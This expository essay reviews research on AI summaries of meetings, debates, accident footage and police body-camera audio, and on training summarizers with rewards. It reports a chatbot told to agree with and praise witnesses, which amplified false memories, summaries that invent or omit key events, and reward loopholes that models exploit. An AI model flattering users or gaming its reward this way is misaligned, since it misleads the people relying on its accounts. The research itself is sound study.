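Twenty students tested the summaries by guessing whether a conversation would end in a toxic comment, without seeing its last few messages. Students who read the full transcript took 132 seconds on average and were right 60% of the time. With the human-written summaries they took 31 seconds and were right 62% of the time, and with GPT-3.5's they took 45 seconds and were right 59% of the time. Software gained more accuracy than the students did. It was right 67.3% of the time with GPT-3.5's summaries of how the conversations developed, compared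 with 58.3% with ordinary summaries and 60% with transcripts.

Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the full transcripts didn't help the students much. The results suggest that a short description of tone can preserve most of the useful clues, but they don't show that the description is fair to the speakers. Ben would dispute a word like "rudely" if a summary used it about him. It would be safer to quote the remark, let readers judge its tone, and report an apology or a withdrawn accusation as an event.

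### Mapping the arguments for and against

Parliamentary debates raise a related problem, because a summary can drop most of the objections to a proposal. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measure this by turning both the debate and its summary into maps of who supports or attacks what. Every proposal starts with a strength of 0.5 and every argument with 0.2. Two attacks of strength $a$ and $b$ combine to $a + b - ab$, and so do two supports. If $v^+$ is the combined support and $v^-$ the combined attack, the strength of the proposal is

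$$\sigma = 0.5 + 0.5\,(v^+ - v^-)$$

A result above 0.5 means net support, and one below 0.5 means net opposition.

Suppose the warehouse meeting was about the proposal "The company handled the leak properly." Ben's remark about the signs supports it with a strength of 0.2, and Chloe's "There was no sign" attacks it with the same strength. Her report on Monday would also attack it at 0.2, but Dev's remark weakens that to 0.16. Chloe's two attacks have a combined strength of 0.328. Amara's remark doesn't count here because it concerns the cause of the fall.

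| Text | Support | Attack | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.2 | 0.328 | 0.436 |
| The faulty three-sentence summary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "Ben said signs were out" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The method would catch the one-sentence summary, which turns slight opposition into support. It would miss the faulty summary, which credits Ben with Chloe's argument, because the strength changes by only 0.064, within the margin of 0.1 that Cunningham and colleagues allow. The faulty summary still contains an argument on each side, and the map doesn't record the wrong attribution.

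The result also depends on how the map is drawn. If Chloe's "There was no sign" attacks Ben's remark instead of the proposal, support and attack are both 0.16 and the transcript scores exactly 0.5. People often disagree about such relations. In the researchers' test, experts on EU politics gave the same label to 76.6% of argument pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which drew the maps for the study, was 68% accurate.

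The researchers compared summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku for two debates in the European Parliament. All four summaries scored between 0.82 and 0.84 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, but the maps showed large differences. In the transcript of the second debate, an average of 50% of the arguments about each proposal were in favour, compared with 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's. One proposal, for the EU to continue a programme for better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, which kept three supporting arguments and only one attack.

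Some of the other figures look worse than they should. At most 53% of the proposals stayed on the same side of 0.5, but a proposal close to 0.5 can cross it after a tiny change, as the one on regulation did in Sonnet's summary. The formula also pulls long debates towards 0.5, because many arguments on both sides bring support and attack close to their maximum of 1. With 45 direct supports and 15 direct attacks, a proposal would have a strength of 0.52. A summary that kept the same proportion, with three supports and one attack, would give it 0.64 and fail the accuracy test. The shift in the share of supporting arguments doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that Haiku made contested proposals look popular.

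### When balance misleads

Summaries can also err in the other direction and make an argument look more even than it was. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated online discussions, some with AI summaries. When a summary described the discussion in words, people mistook polarized threads for balanced ones and changed their opinions less. When it instead showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, people moved further towards the majority than they did from reading the comments alone. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the study, GPT-4.5 generated the discussions and all the participants were American, so summaries of real arguments may have different effects.

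Readers can't tell from either format who is right. "Colleagues disagreed about the sign" could make Ben's claim and Chloe's denial look equally well supported when one is better supported. "25% of participants denied that there was a sign" makes Chloe sound like an outlier, although only Ben claimed that signs were out. The percentage counts Amara and Dev, who said nothing about it. In a small group, naming who said what avoids both problems.

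It also matters when people see the summary. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found that AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments but also made the comments more similar to the summary. This is another reason to collect each party's own account before showing anyone a summary. Whoever decides the dispute may also do better to read the parties' statements first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 278 people in which AI summaries of product reviews had more influence on those who read them before the reviews. An insurer could easily form a first impression of a dispute in the same way.

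Rules that protect the less satisfied side can make false balance worse. Suppose ten people walked past the leak and nine of them say there was no sign. Ben rates "Nine of ten witnesses said there was no sign" at 2, and Chloe rates it at 9. Both rate "Witnesses disagreed about the sign" at 5. The vague sentence has the higher product (25 to 18), the higher minimum (5 to 2) and the smaller difference between ratings (0 to 7). The informative sentence has the higher mean (5.5 to 5), but only because Chloe likes it so much. A party with a weak case has the most to gain from vagueness, and the other three rules let that party insist on it.

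Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect their rule to favour accurate texts, because opponents will object to misleading arguments, but they haven't tested this. The hostile media study gives some reason for doubt, since each side objected that the same broadcast favoured the other. Stray and colleagues also discuss the criticism that treating unequal parties equally can preserve the inequality, and answer that people often dispute which side has more power. That answer is fair for national politics but less convincing when a company and an injured employee disagree about the company's minutes.

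It is therefore safer to check the factual claims first and use the parties' ratings only to choose among summaries that pass. If camera footage shows there was no sign in the aisle, the summary should include this next to Ben's statement, even if Ben then gives the summary a 1.

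## Checking incident summaries against recordings and witnesses

If a camera filmed the warehouse aisle, someone can check a summary of the accident against the footage, whatever Ben and Chloe think of the wording. What the footage shows doesn't depend on anyone's memory or interests, but it may not settle everything. A sign could have stood just outside the frame, and a camera in the aisle wouldn't show whether Chloe reported the leak.

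### Scoring a summary against a list of facts

The checker first watches the recording and lists the key facts. Only then does anyone read the summary and mark each fact as stated ($S$), omitted ($O$) or wrong ($W$). The score is the share of the facts that the summary states correctly:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S}{S + O + W}$$

Inventions go into a separate count, because they don't correspond to anything on the list.

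Suppose the footage shows the six facts below, and an AI system summarizes it as "Amara carried a box past a warning sign and slipped on the wet floor while a forklift drove by."

| Key fact | Wording in the summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| There was water on the floor | "the wet floor" | Stated |
| No sign stood beside the water | "past a warning sign" | Wrong |
| Amara was carrying a box | "carried a box" | Stated |
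| She skidded | "slipped" | Stated |
| She hit Chloe | None | Omitted |
| Ben came to help | None | Omitted |

The summary scores 3/6, or 0.5, with one invented detail, the forklift. A checker who read the summary first would look for the sign, the box and the forklift, and might not notice that it left out a collision. Listing the facts beforehand also stops a company from picking the ones its product got right.

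Like *FActScore*, this score treats all facts as equally important. A summary that mentioned the collision but not the box would also get 0.5, although an insurer would much prefer it. The simplest fix is to mark a few facts as essential beforehand and fail any summary that misses one. The checker also needs a rule for vague wording, such as "an incident involving a colleague", or two people will judge the same sentence differently.

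### Twenty summaries of a car hitting a pedestrian

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) applied this kind of scoring to two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car comes to a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarize each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) reports that the researchers then compared each summary with a list of 19 details about who did what, when and where.

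| Fault | Summaries with it |
|---|---|
| Left out the collision | 19 of 20 |
| Got a central detail wrong | 13 of 20 |
| Got a minor detail wrong | 18 of 20 |
| Added something that wasn't in the clip | 12 of 20 |

Each summary had 7 to 21 errors and, on average, omitted 51.6% of the central details, or about 10 of the 19. Some added pedestrians, vehicles or erratic driving. According to one, the pedestrian shifted position slightly but didn't enter the road.

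The summaries that left out the collision had room for it, because 300 words is ample for 25 seconds of film. The minimum length may even have led the models to pad. Flash-Lite, a small model built for speed, wasn't the only system that omitted the collision. Each system wrote ten summaries, so if only one of the 20 mentioned it, each left it out at least nine times.

Two short animations and one prompt are too few to establish how often such systems fail in general. But Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that models also have trouble with real footage. In one out of four cases, they couldn't identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

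### What a wrong summary does to a witness

Sim and colleagues tested whether reading a bad summary would change what a witness remembered, rather than lead the witness to correct it.

Researchers recruited American adults online and showed each of them one of two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary of their clip and answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip itself. One question was whether a car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Some participants read a summary that named the correct sign, and others read one in which the researchers had changed it. Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian article *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* that 360 people began the experiment, 331 finished it, and 328 passed the attention checks.

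Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one, which is worse than guessing. Participants generally remembered the clip, since 96.6% knew that the accident happened in daylight, and the average across the 11 other questions was 91.4%.

A rough calculation shows how many people the summary influenced. Assume that a share $r$ of people remember the sign whatever they read, a share $f$ follow the summary, and a share $g$ guess and are right half the time. Then

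$$r + f + \tfrac{g}{2} = 0.836 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r + \tfrac{g}{2} = 0.448$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $f = 0.388$. Since the three shares add up to 1, $g$ is 0.328 and $r$ is 0.284. On these assumptions, about 39% of people followed the summary when they answered, and only 28% remembered the sign in a way the summary couldn't change.

The 39% may include people who never noticed the sign and believed the summary. For them, the summary filled a gap in memory rather than replacing something they knew. Either way, an insurer or a court would have the same problem, because a witness who appears to confirm the summary is only repeating it.

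ScholarPeer's article overstates the result by reporting that "everyone" who read a summary with the wrong detail later misremembered it. Nearly half of these readers chose the right sign.

Telling people that an AI wrote the text made little difference. Among those who read the misleading summary, 46.3% of those who thought an AI wrote it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a professional transcriber did. But if the groups were of similar size, each had about 82 people, and the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points either way. A warning could therefore help moderately without this experiment detecting it.

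The design probably favoured a large effect. Sim and colleagues modelled their experiment on ones that Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns ran in 1978, using slides of an accident and the same two signs. According to SmarterArticles, the 1978 experiments found that misleading information impaired memory more when it came just before the memory test than just after the event. Sim and colleagues put it just before the test. They also planted the error themselves in one of the better summaries, so the experiment shows what a plausible error can do, but not how often the models' own errors have that effect. A reader might well reject a summary with a more obvious error, such as leaving out the whole collision.

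Participants in that experiment also only had to read the summary, whereas an officer or colleague who receives a draft is supposed to check it. A study by Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, came closer to that situation. Its 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report distorted both what people remembered and how they perceived the incident. Actively reviewing the report was one of two safeguards that helped, but the team describes the protection as only partial in its conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026).

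### When a chatbot asks the questions

The questions that software asks a witness can do similar damage. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

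One group answered the questions in a written survey and another through a chatbot with a fixed script. A third group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer, and the researchers had instructed the model to agree. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the footage might show the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. A control group skipped the questioning. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people in each group accepted afterwards.

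| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with the answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues describe the 36.4% as a share of users, but it is the average number of false memories, 1.82, divided by five. The fixed chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the harm came from the agreement and praise rather than from talking to software. People in the last group were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and they were still more confident a week later.

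Chatbots often agree with people without being told to, so a program that helps Chloe check a summary could easily reply, "Good catch, that matches what the others said." It should instead record her answer and move on.

### Taking the witness's account first

These experiments suggest a simple change to any participant check. Chloe should first describe the accident in her own words, then answer open questions such as "What was on the floor?" The person running the check saves her account with the time before showing her the summary. If she then changes her mind about the sign, both versions stay in the file.

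Having witnesses write down what they remember before they read the summary is useful when they say little. At the meeting, Amara never mentioned a sign. If she writes "I don't remember whether there was a sign" before reading anything, the insurer knows that she can't settle the dispute. If she first reads "Signs were in place" and then agrees, Ben appears to have a second witness.

Asking witnesses to describe the event again takes time, and it means taking an injured or frightened person through the event once more. It also produces two accounts that will differ in small ways, because people rarely tell a story twice in the same words, and a lawyer can make an innocent difference look like a lie. The effort is probably not worth it for a routine staff meeting, but ten minutes per witness is a small amount of time for an accident with a compensation claim.

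A first account can also be wrong. Chloe may have looked the other way, or talked to Amara before anyone asked her to write anything down, and Ben may lie. Recalling an event before reading about it doesn't reliably protect a person's memory from what they read. In 2009, Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that people who had recalled a film before hearing a misleading account of it were more likely to repeat the false details later. A first account is still useful because a later summary can't alter the saved copy. If Chloe's testimony a year later differs from it, the first version deserves more weight on anything the summary also mentioned.

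### How software drafts a police report

This matters most in policing, because the officer who checks the summary is also a witness to the incident. The best-known program is Draft One, from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. ACLU (2024), a white paper by the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes such programs, describes how Draft One worked at the time. The officer selected a body-camera video, the software transcribed the audio, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual police report format. The officer then edited the text.

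The draft therefore describes what "I" did in words the officer didn't write. It can also miss anything that made no recognizable sound. If an officer draws a gun without speaking, the transcript doesn't include it. Any transcription error also goes into the narrative.

Axon makes the officer fill in what the draft leaves out. A sample draft it published about a speeding driver has gaps marked "INSERT" for details such as any checks on the driver's licence and what happened after the recording ended. Police Magazine reports that officers must also sign off on the report's accuracy before the next round of human review, and that Axon has calibrated the model to prevent speculation.

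The gaps are better than an "approve" button because they force an officer to engage with the draft, but the officer can fill a gap without checking the sentence before it. One gap is for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation", which encourages the officer to supply a reason even if there wasn't a clear one at the time. The sample also includes the claim that the driver "expressed appreciation for the warning". Someone could check the driver's words against the audio, but calling them appreciation is an interpretation, and the officer signs it as an observation.

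Absurd errors, such as a report that an officer turned into a frog, are easy to catch. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) presents subtler errors as a greater concern, such as a report that a suspect reached "into" a waistband when the suspect actually reached "toward" it. The reported version could justify a shooting. A tired officer who reads the draft a few hours later may no longer be sure which happened, and the memory experiments suggest that reading it could convince the officer of the wrong version.

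The error can then reach a courtroom in both the report and the officer's testimony, because officers commonly reread their reports before they testify, often months later. A jury might take the agreement between the two as confirmation, although the officer's memory and the report would share the same mistake.

### Time saved and accuracy

Police departments have good reasons to want help writing reports. Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024) cites an estimate that reports take up 30% to 40% of an average American patrol officer's shift. Michigan departments also struggle to find enough staff. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes Axon's program as a way to free officers there for basic duties, and reports the company's claim that it halves report-writing time.

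Fortune (2024) reports that Matt Gilmore, a sergeant in Oklahoma City, would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search with a police dog. Instead, an AI program produced a first draft from the sounds and radio traffic picked up by the microphone. The draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned and Gilmore didn't remember hearing. Including such details is an advantage over an officer working from memory, but because Gilmore didn't remember this one, he could confirm it only by going back to the recording.

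Independent research casts doubt on whether Draft One saves officers time. In a randomized trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues found in 2024 that officers who used it took about as long over their reports as officers who didn't. In *AI is writing police reports*, Fradella and White (2026) likewise conclude that studies find no time saved, and that errors can get in even when officers review the drafts. Officers may type less but spend the time saved correcting errors and filling gaps.

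If Axon's figure is right, the program would still save time even with a first account from memory. Halving Gilmore's 30 to 45 minutes would save 15 to 22 minutes, and a five-minute dictated account would use about a quarter to a third of that. If the program saves no time, the account would add five minutes to the work, but the main reason for using the program would also be gone.

Axon supports its claims of quality partly with a double-blind comparison of its drafts and reports that officers wrote alone. The 24 independent experts included district attorneys, police commanders and inclusion scholars. Hiding who wrote each report was a good choice, but a report can seem clear and complete and still be false. A stronger test would score both kinds of report on the same incidents against a list of key facts from the video. Officers also forget things and have their own interests, so the AI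 drafts might well be more accurate on some facts.

The same test could help check for a problem that Stanley (2026) describes in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the ACLU. Companies that sell both report-writing software and other police equipment have an interest in how reports describe that equipment. Stanley argues that they could train a model to leave their products out or present them favourably. The argument rests on incentives and doesn't show that any company has done this. An auditor could look for such bias by comparing how often drafts omit the use of the vendor's own devices with how often they omit the use of a rival's.

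### Disclosure and the first draft

Measuring how well officers check these drafts requires both the draft and the signed report. Two members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in Techdirt's *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025) that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could tell whether a mistake in a signed report came from the officer or the model. Axon said it did this to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work. That work is a real burden, but a defendant may need the drafts.

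Two states passed laws on this in 2025.

| | Utah (Senate Bill 180) | California (Senate Bill 524) |
|---|---|---|
| Report must disclose the use of AI | Yes | Yes, and name the program |
| Officer must vouch for its accuracy | Yes | Yes, with a signature |
| Department must keep the first draft | No | Yes, for as long as the final report |
| Department must log who used the AI and which footage | No | Yes |

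Disclosure is useful to a defence lawyer, who then knows to ask for the recording. It probably does little for the officer, who already knows that an AI wrote the draft and whose memory the draft may distort anyway. California's rule also allows a department to check how well officers correct these drafts. Suppose a department compares 50 first drafts with the video and finds 40 factual errors, 30 of which are still in the signed reports. The officers caught a quarter of the errors, so the department would know that a signature is weak evidence of accuracy. It would need to count separately any new errors that officers introduced.

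Prosecutors also have reason to be careful, because their cases depend on these reports. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use such software, and the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has urged caution.

### The people in the report

Everyone who reviews the report before it is final works for the police. Drivers, suspects and victims supply much of the audio but do not help check the report. By contrast, an asylum claimant can at least correct the transcript, and a patient can often read the doctor's note. A defendant usually sees the police report only after the prosecution has begun, and most American convictions follow guilty pleas, so many reports are never questioned at trial.

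As with social workers' notes, the police may have to withhold parts of a draft for safety, but they can still check each person's own statements. An officer could read or play back to a victim the sentences that report what the victim said, and note any objection beside them. A suspect's lawyer could check the sentences that report the suspect's words against the recording. The officer should take the victim's or suspect's own account first, because showing a suspect the draft beforehand would reveal what others had said and could change what an honest suspect remembers.

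## Training models on participants' judgements

When a victim tells an officer that a sentence in a report is wrong, the correction fixes only that report. The model that drafted it hasn't changed and may make the same kind of error again. A developer who collects thousands of such corrections can use them to train the model. No published system seems to do exactly this with summaries of what people said, but several do something similar.

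### From a correction to a reward

Suppose Chloe sees two versions of a sentence about the warehouse meeting, "Ben said the leak had been reported on Monday" and "Chloe said the leak had been reported on Monday," and picks the second. The developer stores her choice with what she said at the meeting, and does the same for many other people and meetings.

The developer then trains a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a summary. It takes person $i$'s own words, $x_i$, and a summary $y$, and returns a score $r_\phi(x_i, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. If the person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

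$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y^+) - r_\phi(x_i, y^-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that the person prefers $y^+$. If the reward model gives Chloe's choice 1.2 and the other version 0.2, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the scores, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training changes the model more.

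One reward model can serve many people because it takes each person's words as input. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of loss but models each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. This should help with people who have rated only a few summaries.

The simplest use of a reward model is selection. The summarizer writes, say, 16 summaries of a meeting, and the software keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the summarizer. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the summarizer. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the summarizer writes several summaries of the same transcript, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, to preserve its ability to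 write.

The reward can also include direct checks of the summary. A simple combination, invented here as an illustration, is

$$R = S - M + \min_i c_i$$

$S$ is the share of claims that some line of the transcript supports, and $M$ is the share credited to the wrong person or group. The last term is the lowest coverage of any participant. The equal weights are arbitrary.

| Summary of the warehouse meeting | $S$ | $M$ | Lowest coverage | $R$ |
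|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty three sentences | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus the names of the four people present | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.56 |
| "Amara said the floor was wet" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four accounts, each under the right name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The full account scores highest only because of the coverage term, without which the one-sentence summary would score just as well. Listing the people present is still a loophole, and here it almost triples the reward. Subtracting 0.2 for each misattribution, instead of the share of misattributed claims, would halve that gain. A model produces many summaries during training, so it is likely to find such loopholes.

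### Predicting whether each person will agree

The closest existing systems predict whether people will endorse a statement written for their group. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK, divided them into 746 small groups and asked them political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person wrote a short opinion. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla generated 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. A reward model then used each person's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each candidate. The software combined the predictions for each candidate, by averaging them in the main version, and showed the group the candidate with the highest score.

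Participants rated the statements from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality. The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of agreement ratings by the same person. Six ratings give up to 15 pairs, and the researchers discarded ties. They also fine-tuned Chinchilla on the statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They went through the whole cycle of rating and training twice.

Groups preferred the resulting statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. Most of this gain came from fine-tuning. Choosing the best of 16 candidates also helped, but its effect on agreement was less than a third as large. Participants preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time, although the other members hadn't been trying to write something everyone could accept.

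The researchers also tested whether the statements depended on what these particular people had written. They left one or two opinions out when generating some of the statements, without telling the participants. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. A developer could test a participant check the same way, by removing Chloe's remarks from the transcript before the model summarizes it. If her rating doesn't fall, it is a poor measure of whether the summary includes what she said.

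Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between choosing the statement with the highest predicted average rating and the one with the highest predicted minimum. The two rules may often have led to the same choice. They could lead to different choices in a dispute where one side wants the other's account removed.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) added a round of criticism. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five.

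Each person first privately writes an opinion. The system generates many candidate statements, predicts how each person would rank them, and holds a simulated election. The group ranks the top candidates, and everyone writes a private criticism of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, which the group ranks. Finally, each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one. Across three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time.

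To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training, and they earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and the mediators' 44%. Although the machine's statements were longer (126 words compared with 105), people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. But the mediators were amateurs, so the result is only weak evidence of how the system compares with professionals.

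A panel of 155 people who hadn't taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the amateurs' statements. They found no difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view, which are the two questions that matter most for a summary.

The criticism round seemed to help minorities. The researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones. But this weight measures only where a text falls between the two sides, not whether it contains the minority's reasons. For example,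 "There may have been a sign" falls between Ben's account and Chloe's, although neither of them said it.

The discussion also changed what people thought. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said afterwards that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own written opinion. Such shifts are welcome in a citizens' assembly, but they make a rating given after discussion a poor check on a record of what people said earlier. If Chloe decides after an hour of discussion that there may have been a sign after all, she could endorse a statement that misreports what she said at the start.

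### Agreement is not accuracy

Bakker and colleagues note that a summary should be true to the facts in its source, whereas a consensus statement should win the agreement of a particular group. An example they picked at random shows how much these aims can differ. Of three people asked about lower speed limits, two thought the current limits were mostly fine. The third supported lower limits, mentioning pollution, fuel and road deaths. The model's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," and went on to call for more education about the effects of driving too fast.

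The third person might accept this as a compromise, but it is a false report of the three opinions, in the same way as "The team agreed that the wet floor caused the accident." A reward model trained on endorsement would score it highly if dissenters tend to accept such compromises. A developer training a summarizer would have to ask participants a narrower question, whether the text states each person's position correctly.

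*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) comes closer to that question. Over five rounds, language models playing lawmakers in a debate each rate how well the candidate statements represent their own viewpoints, and the statement with the highest average rating wins. No lawmaker has confirmed these ratings.

*Habermolt* (2026) gives real people their own AI agents, which write and rank statements on their behalf. Agents expressed more varied opinions when they had interviewed their users about the specific topic. Without such an interview, they may have defaulted to the model's own view. An agent representing Chloe would be no use in the dispute about the sign unless it had asked her about the sign. *Habermolt* also used two LLM judges to compare ten ways of combining the agents' views, and found that more representative statements tended to give policymakers less to act on.

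*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* proposes DeliberationJudge as a reward model, which could be a ready-made alternative, but nobody appears to have published a summarizer trained with it. DeliberationJudge is only moderately accurate, and because it learned from proxy raters, a summarizer trained with it would learn to satisfy them rather than the people whose words it summarizes.

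### Rewards that need no participants

Most researchers who train models to be faithful use automatic checks instead. These are cheap, and they work on any text without anyone's help. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a model when an entailment model judged that the article $x$ supported its summary $y$:

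$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\log p(\text{supported} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the original model, so the second term is the penalty for moving away from the original. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, human raters found 56.6% of the summaries of 100 BBC articles fully supported, compared with 27.3% before this training. They also rated the new summaries more concise and better at picking out the main point.

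The entailment model accepted a much higher share of the new summaries, 94.7% across the full test set. The researchers examined 39 summaries that most of the raters had rejected. Of these, 28 included a small detail that wasn't in the article, such as a name, a number or a job title. The entailment model had accepted most of these additions, so the reward couldn't train the summarization model to leave them out.

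Training also made the summaries less detailed. For a version with a stronger penalty, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose label from the entailment model had changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the summarizer had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one. For example, two astronauts who "landed in Florida" became astronauts who "returned to Earth". The smallest model they tested ended up writing summaries half as long as the human ones. Such a loss of detail would matter more in a summary of the warehouse meeting, where a model might write only that colleagues had discussed an accident.

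Later rewards try to prevent this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to give long answers to factual questions. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. It had found a way to be accurate and detailed without answering the question. Their final reward is

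$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number, and $B$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. Across six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. In meeting minutes, however, the detail term would reward ten facts from Ben more than one from Chloe. Basing the reward on how well the minutes cover the least-covered participant would be safer.

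Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained a model with a reward of 1 if nothing in its answer contradicted the documents that a search had found, and 0 otherwise. This reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when the researchers used a graded reward.

This reward would work less well for the warehouse summary. If the model deleted "Signs were in place", the other two sentences might get the full reward, because no line of the transcript contradicts "The team agreed" or "Ben said". To catch them, the check would have to require support for every claim. But then nearly all summaries of a long meeting might contain an error and get 0, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of summaries with equal rewards.

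*Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a team that trained its summarizer on conversations and rewarded it for matching the names and other entities in the source. Like a word count, this reward may not detect when a summary credits a statement to the wrong speaker.

In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) mention misattribution as one of the errors they want to reduce. Their reward combines similarity to a human summary, a suitable length and a grade from an AI judge. On short everyday chats, adding the grade raised the share of supported claims from 0.685 to 0.835. They didn't count misattributions separately, so it isn't clear how many of the corrected errors were misattributions.

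The grade gives 40% of the marks for covering the key information, 30% for understanding implied attitudes and motives, 20% for faithfulness and 10% for conciseness. Giving more marks for inferring attitudes and motives than for faithfulness may suit a chat between friends. In minutes of a dispute, it could encourage a model to write "Dev suspected that Chloe had never reported the leak", which only Dev could confirm. Mei and colleagues also report that their model's summaries scored higher on preference than the human ones, by 0.668 to 0.497, but another model assigned those scores, too.

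Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained a model to keep running notes on what a chatbot's user wants. One part of the reward measures how well the notes predict the user's real goals and preferences. The other measures how much more probable the notes $z$ become once a model has seen the latest exchange and the previous notes, which together make up $h$:

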